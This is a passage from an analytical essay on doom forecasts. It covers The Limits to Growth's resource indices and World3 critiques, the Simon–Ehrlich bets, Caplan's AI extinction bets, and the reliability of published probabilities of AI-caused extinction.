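The dates critics most often quote come from a table of minerals and fuels. Its first measure is the static index, the number of years known reserves would last at the current rate of use. *The Limits to Growth* treats this index as misleading because use was rising, so it adds an exponential index.

If the world uses an amount U of a metal this year and use grows at a rate r, total use over t years is U(e^(rt) − 1)/r. Known reserves equal sU, where s is the static index. The reserves run out when total use equals sU, which gives t = ln(rs + 1)/r.

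For copper, the book lists known reserves of 308 million tons, a static index of 36 years and average growth in use of 4.6% a year, all from the US Bureau of Mines. The exponential index is ln(0.046 × 36 + 1)/0.046, or about 21 years. With five times the reserves, the static index rises to 180 years, but the exponential index rises only 27 years, to about 48. The choice of growth rate matters less: with known reserves, the Bureau's high and low estimates, 5.8% and 3.4%, give about 19 and 24 years.

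| Resource | Static index (years) | Exponential index (years) | Exponential index, five times the reserves (years) | 1972 plus the exponential index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 | 1981 |
| Mercury | 13 | 13 | 41 | 1985 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 | 1992 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 | 1993 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 22 | 49 | 1994 |

In 1989 the science writer Ronald Bailey reported in *Forbes* that the book had predicted the exhaustion of gold by 1981, mercury by 1985, petroleum by 1992 and copper by 1993. These are the dates in the table's last column, which does not appear in the book. The mercury date repeats an apparent error in the original table, which prints an index of 13 years although the listed inputs give about 11. The Bureau's figures also describe conditions in about 1970, so a copper date counted from then would be 1991.

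Whether *The Limits to Growth* invited this reading is less clear than either side usually admits. It defined the exponential index as "the probable lifetime of each resource", assuming that growth in use continued, and stated that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth". People use "probable" and "actually" in forecasts, and quotations can easily omit the assumption of continued growth.

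However, the column that critics quote is next to one for five times the reserves. On the next page, *The Limits to Growth* says that real availability would depend on factors "much more complicated" than either index, including prices, substitutes and mining technology. It then gives a fuller calculation for chromium, which had a static index of about 400 years and an exponential index of 95. With rising costs and substitution included, the lifetime was 125 years, and mining gradually faded out. A critic who cites 1993 for copper uses the most alarming column and leaves out its condition, the figure for five times the reserves, and the warning that availability depends on more than the indices.

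In January 1972 *Time* introduced the findings with an imagined scene of cold furnaces in Pittsburgh and a few plague survivors growing food on Los Angeles freeway strips. The magazine treated such an outcome as inevitable if society kept pursuing growth. In the book's foreword, the publisher called on readers to consider "concerted action now" to keep the planet habitable.

The table did worse than its defenders sometimes suggest, because its longer estimate for copper, 48 years from 1970, also ran out in 2018. The formula assumed that use would grow by 4.6% a year, which would have taken it to more than nine times its 1970 level by then. According to US Geological Survey figures, mine output was between three and four times its 1970 level. Growth had fallen short of the assumed rate, so the calculation was never tested. The estimate of known reserves was also a poor guide to how much copper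 there was. Miners had extracted more than 308 million tons by the early 2000s, and known reserves are now about three times what they were in 1970. Companies explore for new deposits when they expect to need them, so reserve figures reflect expected demand more than the total amount of copper in the Earth's crust.

### The critics of 1972 and 1973

Some of these objections reached the Club of Rome before publication. Its members presented the findings in Moscow and Rio de Janeiro in the summer of 1971 and sent a draft to about forty people. Reviewers thought the model gave too little weight to technology and to undiscovered raw materials. In a commentary at the back of the book, the Club's executive committee answered that new discoveries would only postpone shortages and that technical advances would probably come too late.

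The economist Carl Kaysen, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1972 that tons are the wrong measure of a resource. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to use less, switch to something else and work poorer deposits. World3 has no prices, but it represents scarcity more crudely by making extraction take up more and more capital. The two sides disagreed over how far substitution could go before extraction took up too much capital, and World3 could not settle this because it had only one generalised resource.

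In 1973 the Yale economist William Nordhaus criticized World2, the prototype that Forrester had published in 1971, in an article subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He objected that Forrester had not drawn the model's relationships from observation. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had taken individual relationships out of the model and compared them with statistics that reflected many influences at once.

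Part of the charge applies to World3 too, as *The Limits to Growth* acknowledges. The modellers had almost no evidence about how global pollution affects length of life, so they chose a curve on which ten times the 1970 level has almost no effect and a hundred times has a large one. The book calls this a "best guess" and keeps it because other plausible curves did not change the overall pattern. That is a reasonable defence of the pattern but not of any date, since the book admits that different numbers could change the time of a collapse.

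In the most damaging test of the model, Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman and colleagues at the University of Sussex ran it themselves for *Models of Doom* (1973). When they added steady yearly progress in finding and recycling resources, controlling pollution and raising harvests, the collapse was postponed indefinitely.

The MIT team had assumed a single cut in pollution per unit of output, to a quarter of its previous level, in 1975. If output grows by 4% a year, it quadruples in about 35 years, and total pollution is then back where it started. If pollution per unit instead falls by 4% every year, total pollution never rises. The Sussex group replaced the single cut with reductions that continue as long as growth does, which removed the assumption that made the collapse unavoidable.

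The MIT authors argued that improvement could not continue forever. They cited a sugar-beet plant where removing the first 30% of the organic waste cost less than a dollar a pound, but the cost reached $60 a pound by the time 95% had been removed. In a reply printed with the American edition of *Models of Doom*, they traced their disagreement with their critics to opposing views of humanity's place in nature. They were right that progress of that kind must end somewhere, since a plant cannot remove more than all of its waste, but the evidence of 1972 did not show whether it would end before 2100 or long after. The claim that growth would "certainly" stop within a century depended on that unknown timing.

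Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, argues that World3's charts and numbers gave Ehrlich's ideas an illusory objectivity, much as simulations now do for AI doom. The charts probably did impress people, but the two forecasts differed. Ehrlich expected mass famine in the 1970s, while in World3's standard run food per person keeps rising for decades after 1970. World3's assumptions were also written down, so the Sussex group could change one and see the collapse disappear, which nobody could do with Ehrlich's lecture notes.

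### Comparisons with later data

In *Beyond the Limits* (1992), three of the original authors argued that the previous two decades had mainly supported their conclusions and that humanity had already overshot the Earth's capacity. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018), a survey of resource management models, also cites studies in which data since 1972 support the main features of the first book's "predictions," a word its authors had tried to avoid.

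A 2008 study by Graham Turner of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, did the most to revive the book's reputation. Turner compared data for 1970 to 2000 with the standard run, the run with all technologies and the stabilised world, and found that the standard run fitted best. He used carbon dioxide as a proxy for pollution, and estimates of energy resources as a proxy for all nonrenewable resources.

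Turner's result is good evidence that the world did not adopt the stabilising policies or the sweeping technical changes that the other two runs introduce in 1975. It is very weak evidence of a coming collapse, because the collapse in the standard run comes after 2000.

A riddle from *The Limits to Growth* illustrates the difficulty. A lily doubles in size every day and will cover its pond in 30 days. If the pond were twice as large, the lily would need 31. Measuring the lily every morning for 25 days would confirm the doubling but would not show which pond it was in, because on day 25 it covers only about 3% of the smaller one.

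In World3, the standard run and the run with doubled resources differ only in the size of the original resource stock. In the standard run about 95% of that stock remains in 1970, so scarcity has hardly begun to affect industry, and the two runs stay close together until it does. If both runs lead to nearly the same population, food supply and output in 2000, the data for that year are about equally probable under each, so someone who thought the runs equally likely in 1972 would have little reason to favor either one. A version with steady technical progress and no collapse might have fitted the same decades just as well.

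In 2021 Gaya Herrington, a sustainability researcher, compared newer data with four runs of the 2004 version of the model, including the run with doubled resources, which Turner had left out. She measured the gaps in both level and rate of change for variables that included population, food, industrial output, pollution and human welfare. The two closest matches were now the doubled-resources run, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and the run with all technologies, which in the 2004 version ends in a more moderate decline. Turner's best match was no longer among them. Herrington noted that the differences between the runs were often small, and that the runs diverge much more after 2020.

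Other researchers have adjusted the model to fit the data. In 2015 Roberto Pasqualino and colleagues recalibrated it to data from 1995 to 2012, and found that the world had invested more in controlling pollution and raising food production than the standard assumptions implied. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues changed its parameters repeatedly until its output matched the historical record more closely. They made the largest changes to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution does harm and the time it takes to build on land. In their recalibrated model the world still overshoots and collapses, but most variables peak at higher levels and a few years later than before.

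That exercise shows that World3 can fit the record and still collapse. The fitting changed the model's parameter values but kept the feedbacks that produce the decline, so the result does not show that the collapse follows from the record.

The predicted dates have also begun to move. In a 2014 update, Turner wrote that industrial output per person in the standard run starts to fall in about 2015. Actual output per person was higher in the early 2020s than in 2015, and the 2023 version by Nebel's team puts the turning point later. The team published their method and fitted the model to data, which Ehrlich did not do when he added a decade to his famine forecast in 1971. But if industry is still growing in the mid-2030s, another recalibration could move the peak again, and the original deadline of 2072 would still be more than 35 years away.

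## Bets that gave a warning a deadline

Ehrlich postponed the famines he had predicted, and researchers who refitted World3 moved its peak. A bet makes such changes harder, because the parties must agree beforehand on an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding who won.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity would overcome shortages, challenged Ehrlich in *Social Science Quarterly*. According to a review from the Independent Institute, Simon asked how often a prophet could be wrong before people stopped believing him. He offered to take Ehrlich's even-money bet on England or, more realistically, to stake $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run.

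### Five metals, 1980 to 1990

Simon let his opponents choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten largely on instinct and chose a period of ten years.

The bet covered $200 worth of each of five metals at September 1980 prices, $1,000 in total. If the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after adjustment for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, since prices cannot fall below zero, but Simon's possible loss had no limit. All five prices fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07 with no note, according to Reason's *Betting on Humanity's Future*.

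Reason and Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) both take the payment to mean that the basket lost more than half its value. The prices in the Our World in Data article do not support this. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by about 24%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. Even if tin and tungsten had become worthless, Ehrlich would have owed less than about $500 in 1980 dollars. He probably paid in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so his check would have been worth about $365 in 1980 dollars, which implies that the basket fell by a little over a third.

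The bet was on metal prices, so it did not test Ehrlich's famine forecasts. Simon's offer had explicitly included grain, so Ehrlich could have bet on food prices, and Hannah Ritchie, who wrote the Our World in Data article, finds it unclear why he agreed to bet on materials instead. Metal prices were more relevant to *The Limits to Growth*, but their fall by 1990 did not contradict that book either, since its standard run shows collapse only after 2000.

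Ehrlich did not change his mind after losing. Meadows (1991), a newspaper column by *The Limits to Growth*'s lead author, quotes him as saying that the bet "doesn't mean anything" and that the metals would become more expensive "eventually", which removed the deadline the bet had given his claim. Meadows also describes a bet that an environmental pessimist won. The climate scientist James Hansen had bet $100 that one of the years 1990 to 1992 would be the warmest on record by three separate measures, and 1990 was. His opponent, Hugh Ellsaesser, said that Hansen had been lucky and that his own opinion was unchanged.

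### How much Simon's win proved

In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet with US Geological Survey prices for 1900 to 2008. For each starting year, they tracked the inflation-adjusted price of a basket that began with equal dollar amounts of the five metals.

| Length of bet | Number of periods | Ehrlich wins | Simon wins | Ehrlich's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
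| 10 years | 99 | 61.6% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| 25 years | 84 | 59.5% | 40.5% | 15.0% |

The decade that began in 1980 was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side, and the decade from 1998 to 2008 was the best. Kiel and colleagues concluded that Simon had been lucky. However, their 99 periods overlap heavily, since a bet from 1950 to 1960 shares nine years with one from 1951 to 1961, and the data contain only about ten separate decades. In an earlier study that they cite, Simon would have won five of the century's ten decades and a bet over the whole century.

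Ehrlich would have won most of the reruns, but that would not have made him right about scarcity. Ritchie found that the five prices were not much different from those of 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. The reruns therefore mostly reflect price fluctuations in a century when the metals did not run out, and even then Simon would have won only about four bets in ten. If we assume that he would have won two in ten had Ehrlich been right about the 1980s, his victory was about twice as likely under his own view as under Ehrlich's. England's survival was equally weak evidence against Ehrlich's 50% forecast.

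Metal prices also respond to much besides scarcity. Meadows pointed out that the 1979 oil shock had pushed them to a peak just as the bet began. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to one another, not how much remains in total. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, analyse the bet as a short sale, as if Simon had sold the metals Ehrlich had chosen in 1980 and had to buy them back ten years later. On that view, the 1980 price already included whatever shortages traders expected, so Ehrlich had to be right about scarcity and foresee more of it than the market did.

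Meadows reported a suggestion that Ehrlich should have bet on a physical measure, such as the grade of ore mined or the capital needed to produce a ton of metal, which is how World3 represents scarcity. Such a bet would have tested the argument better, but she noted that the figures were hard to obtain.

### The offer of 1995

In the *San Francisco Chronicle* on 12 May 1995, Simon again invited environmentalists to bet, this time that any trend in material human welfare would get worse. Three days later, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends, predicting that all of them would worsen between 1994 and 2004. Econlib (2008) reprints part of their list, which included higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the air, less cropland and a smaller ocean fish catch per person, more deaths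 from AIDS, and a wider gap between rich and poor.

Simon refused, telling the *Chronicle* that he did not offer to bet on "particular physical conditions such as the ozone layer". He said the offer was like responding to a bet that Olympic athletes would perform better by proposing a bet on the weather or the condition of the track. Schneider (1996) objected that Simon's article had claimed improvement in every measure of environmental as well as material welfare. The objection is fair, since Simon had claimed more than he was willing to bet on.

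*Care to Wager Again?*, a 2021 paper by Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, worked out who would have won. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With data up to about 2020, the count was nine to three. Simon would have won nearly all of the bets on the measures he preferred, with skin cancer the exception. Life expectancy, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004.

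The two sets of results are compatible because most of the 15 trends could worsen while people's lives improved. For example, Geloso, writing for the free-market institute AIER, points out that the ocean catch per person fell, but fish farms have helped increase the total supply of fish and seafood per person by 27% since 1994. Carbon dioxide was almost certain to increase whichever man was right. A bet on these trends could reveal little, because the two sides largely agreed about the results and disagreed about their importance.

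In *Truth Serum*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the offer shows that the prospect of betting improves people's thinking, since Ehrlich's usual hyperbole had disappeared. The wording was more restrained, but the 15 claims were no longer the warning that had made Ehrlich famous, and he could have won every one of them without a famine or a collapse. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Ehrlich and his wife called bets "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future". They said that he and Schneider had made the offer partly so that the public would see Simon back down.

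### Paying the pessimist first

Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University, had a long record of winning public bets when he made one with Yudkowsky on the end of the world. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. Yudkowsky would therefore lose even if an AI disaster killed billions of people but left some survivors on the surface.

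In an ordinary bet, the loser pays after the event. If Caplan had agreed to pay after human extinction, Yudkowsky could never have collected. Caplan therefore paid first. Yudkowsky can spend the money while the world lasts, but must repay a larger sum if it survives past the deadline.

This arrangement is a loan. Caplan's money doubles in 13 years, which is a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year (2^(1/13) ≈ 1.055). He described the bet as primarily a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner commented under the post that, apart from the publicity, it was "really just a loan".

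Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet suggests a lower limit on his probability of doom, which depends on how much he discounts future money. If p is the chance he gives to doom before 2030, and r is his yearly discount rate for reasons unrelated to doom, then the repayment he expects to make is worth 200(1 − p)/(1 + r)^13 dollars today. The bet is a good deal for him if that is less than $100, which requires p to be greater than 1 − (1 + r)^13/2.

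| Yearly discount rate (r) | Lowest chance of doom that makes the bet worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

A patient person would need to be quite pessimistic to accept the bet, but someone who strongly prefers money now could accept it without expecting doom at all. An observer cannot tell which kind of person Yudkowsky is.

If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank, we could not infer even this much about his estimate of doom from the bet. At a real interest rate of 3%, he would owe the bank about $147 in 2030 instead of the $200 he owes Caplan, and neither could collect if everyone died. The bank loan is cheaper whatever chance he gives to doom. Caplan's estimate of doom doesn't affect his choice either, because any other investment would also be worthless to him after extinction. He only has to consider whether he can earn more than 5.5% elsewhere.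 Two people who both gave doom a 10% chance could sensibly make this bet with each other.

In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky wrote that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance" on his part. He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. One of his losing bets was against AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. That bet was about an AI milestone and did resolve, but it showed only that Yudkowsky had underestimated AlphaGo.

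### Later bets on AI

In 2026, a second person accepted Caplan's terms. Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, took $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030 (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024, when an opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, to be repaid double if Colbourn or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027.

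| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if humanity survives | Deadline | Equivalent real interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | About 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | At least 19% |

All three are still open. Colbourn's bets seem to reveal more because they double the debt much sooner. If he cared only about the money and otherwise discounted the future at 5% a year, he would have needed to give extinction about a 40% chance by the end of 2027 to accept the 2024 terms. He did put his chance of not having to repay at about 50%. But he also said that he wanted to show he was serious, that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that money for PauseAI was worth far more in 2024 than in 2028. Any of these reasons could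 explain why he accepted the terms, even if his estimate was lower.

Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they would if they took their views seriously. This may be a good argument against someone who thinks extinction by 2030 is nearly certain. It has little force against someone like Hubinger, because a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. That would justify paying only about one percentage point more in interest, which nobody could detect in a person's borrowing.

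Other bets avoid the problem of collecting after extinction by using an event that people would survive. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes his $5,000 bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on whether AI will transform the world economy by the end of 2044. Caplan is the judge, and a fourfold rise in gross world product is one way for Karnofsky to win. But Karnofsky suspects that the changes will be dramatic and doesn't know whether they will be good or bad. He could win because AI had made everyone rich, so the result will be weak evidence about doom.

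A reader who commented on Caplan's 2017 post described a bet much closer to what Yudkowsky claims. The reader said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human values and the world survives. The bet has a condition and no date, like Yudkowsky's warning in *Time*, and survivors could settle it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he gave that combination of events less than a 1% chance. The two could still disagree about whether the condition had been met, because the reader thought it "quite certain" that any future AI would be nonaligned. He might claim his $1,000 for a machine that Yudkowsky considered safely aligned.

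## Probabilities of extinction from AI

Few people who warn about AI have bet money on their predictions, so others can judge them only by what they wrote or said. Many of the best-known warnings lack a date or a probability, and headline writers have altered some of those that include one.

### The wording of the warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no deadline or probability. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% and someone who put it at 50% could both have signed, and no later event could show that either was wrong to do so.

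Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, signed the statement and later, in December 2024, told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. Ball reports that when *Newsnight* asked him in September 2026 about Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in ten years, he called it "not unreasonable". Hinton's own figure, spread evenly over the thirty years, comes to between 3.5% and 7% for the first ten. He may have become more worried since 2024, or he may only have meant that a sensible person could hold Hubinger's view.

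Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the famous sentence from Jacob Coxon's resignation post, and also his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". A poll could test this claim today if those people answered candidly, but humanity's survival past 2030 would not test it.

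In the post that CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reproduces, Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making an AI much smarter than people act as they intend. In a follow-up that NDTV quotes, he called the risk from present models low but was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) points out that the estimate of more than 10% was his own and that Anthropic had not adopted it.

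Headlines simplified both posts. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) omitted Hubinger's "more than", and *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (Williamson, 2026) extended the timeframe of Coxon's warning by about six years. Omitting "more than" affects scoring because "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 80%. If humanity survives to 2037, those probabilities would receive Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.64, so nobody can score Hubinger's forecast until he says which is closer to his view.

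### What the surveys asked

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and worded its question about extinction differently for different groups. One group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second group, whose question added "within the next 100 years", also gave a median of 5%. A third group gave a median of 10% for the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Because different people answered each version, the medians don't show that any individual was inconsistent, but this change in wording seems to have affected the answers at least as much as adding the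 100-year limit did.

More recent medians from superforecasters, people chosen for excellent records on short-range questions, are much lower. The blogger Liam Robins reports them in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026). In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters for the chance that AI would cause the death of at least 10% of humanity. The medians were 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100, all higher than the same group gave in earlier rounds.

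These estimates cover different periods, so the table converts each into a yearly risk, assuming the risk is the same every year. If p is the chance over T years, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T).

| Estimate | Event | Period | Stated chance | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% | More than 1.05% |
| Hinton, 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | 0.35–0.74% |
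| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 (median) | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | To 2050 | 0.88% | 0.04% |

Hubinger's yearly risk estimate is roughly 30 times the superforecasters', even though theirs also covers disasters that kill a tenth of humanity without killing everyone.

### What survival would show

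If humanity is still here in 2031, five years after Hubinger's post, that will be only weak evidence against a claim of exactly 10% risk over ten years. With the risk spread evenly, the probability of surviving the first five years is 0.9^(5/10), or about 0.95, compared with 1 if there is no risk. Someone who had considered the two claims equally likely would still give the 10% claim a probability of about 49%.

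| Claimed chance over ten years | Yearly risk | Relative support after 5 years | Relative support after 10 years | Confidence after 10 years, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 47% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 9% |

Humanity's survival to 2036 would count heavily against a claim that AI had a 90% chance of causing extinction by then. Ehrlich's "blue steam" remark of 1969 made about as strong a claim, so humanity's survival to 1989 was similarly strong evidence against it.

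Forecasters often renew a warning instead of letting it expire. If a researcher announced every year that the next decade carried a 10% risk of extinction, humanity would have to survive for about 284 years before its survival had less than a 5% probability on the researcher's view. If the announced risk were 90%, this would take about 13 years.

Hubinger considers present models fairly safe, so he does not think the risk is spread evenly over the decade. If the whole 10% lay in the second half, surviving the first half would be no evidence against his estimate, and the risk for the remaining five years would still be 10%. If the risk were spread evenly, it would have dropped to about 5% by then. Anyone who wants to learn from years that pass without a catastrophe therefore needs to know in advance how the forecaster divided the risk among them.

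### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

This arithmetic assumes the 10% figure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how anyone could arrive at such a figure. They accept that it can make sense to give a unique event a probability, but they object to using such estimates in public policy, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine.

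A forecaster might justify a probability by pointing to a group of similar past events, called a reference class. Car insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Philip Tetlock argues that even a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past. They argue that none of the proposed reference classes helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Those classes include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people.

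Even without similar past events, a forecaster could derive a probability of extinction from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Thousands of small impacts show how quickly frequency falls as size increases, and data from nuclear tests help estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. But the danger from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

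That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the estimates of AI experts at the 75th percentile were at least 100 times those of superforecasters at the 25th. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot show whose judgement to trust on rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that they report 1% whenever the true probability is lower. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better Brier score.

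That figure depends on the assumption that the two forecasters predict different events, so luck outweighs a tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true chance below 1%. About 80,000 questions would then be enough to tell them apart, including about 800 on such rare events. Roughly four of those 800 events would happen, while the cautious forecaster's figures would imply eight. That is still a lot of questions, though far fewer than a trillion, and skill with ordinary rare events might not carry over to extinction.

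Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect inflated estimates. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom), a person's estimated probability of AI catastrophe, has become a way for safety researchers to show commitment. They add that scoring rules can push forecasters towards the top of their range, as with the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that happens. But if a forecaster finds risks of 0.1% and 10% equally plausible, the score rewards an answer of about 5%, the average. This is also the right figure for deciding how much to spend on precautions, so it is hard to call it a bias.

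Policymakers can misread the numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, roughly a thousand times the figure that Narayanan and Kapoor would accept for that label. They prefer the bluntness of the Center for AI Safety's statement, though they strongly disagree with it. They evidently still hold their view, since their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has since carried the argument with "still" added to the title.

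Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a 15% chance of AI wiping out humanity only sounds like a statement about the world. It contrasts such figures with quantities that researchers can measure, such as how often current alignment techniques fail. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that journalists repeat round numbers without asking for evidence, and suspects that the warnings are advertisements for the technology. The demand for evidence is fair, but someone who cannot tell a 10% risk from a 12% risk ought to give the round number.

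### Replies to the objection

Bayesians treat a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something, so they see nothing strange in assigning one to an unprecedented event. This is a good answer to the Cosmos Institute, but Narayanan and Kapoor already largely agree with it, and a number that accurately expresses a belief can still be a poor guide to what will happen.

A better reply is that people who reject the numbers still make forecasts in words. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase" existential risk. That is also a prediction about unprecedented events, but they don't say how likely the increase is or how large it would be. A reader who commented on their essay asked how they could be so confident if the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever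 wants to restrict freedom. That may be a good political principle, but it doesn't help us estimate how large the danger is.

Numbers also let people find contradictions in their own views. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million. She also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These answers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. The contradiction would have been hidden if she had answered "extremely unlikely", "unlikely" and "more worried".

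Defenders of forecasting also cite its successes with events that looked unprecedented. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate was 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This favours numerical forecasts over headlines, but it is a single case. Countries have also invaded their neighbours many times, so the example does not show that the same method works for events with no such history.

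The two sides agree more about short-term questions. Defenders of the probabilities ask who keeps being surprised by AI progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that having predicted AI milestones well is evidence that someone will keep doing so, though they worry about how the milestones are defined. In 2024 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little.

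### Building an estimate from steps

Some writers answer the charge of guesswork by breaking the estimate into smaller judgements. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise fails, which could happen in four main ways:

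- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that means to destroy us.

Humanity is doomed only if all four safeguards fail. A reader can calculate the chance of that by estimating how likely each safeguard is to fail if the ones before it have failed, then multiplying the four numbers. Cappelen and his co-authors do this for several imagined readers. The table gives the chance that each safeguard succeeds.

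| Imagined reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist gives each failure a ninth of the chance the pessimist does, so over four steps their chances of doom differ by a factor of 6,561. (The article mistakenly applies that ratio to survival, which the optimist considers only about three times as likely as the pessimist does.) Smaller differences also change the result. A reader who gives every safeguard a 44% chance of working arrives at Hubinger's 10% chance of doom, while one who gives each a 68% chance arrives at 1%. It is hard to imagine evidence today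 that would settle which reader is right.

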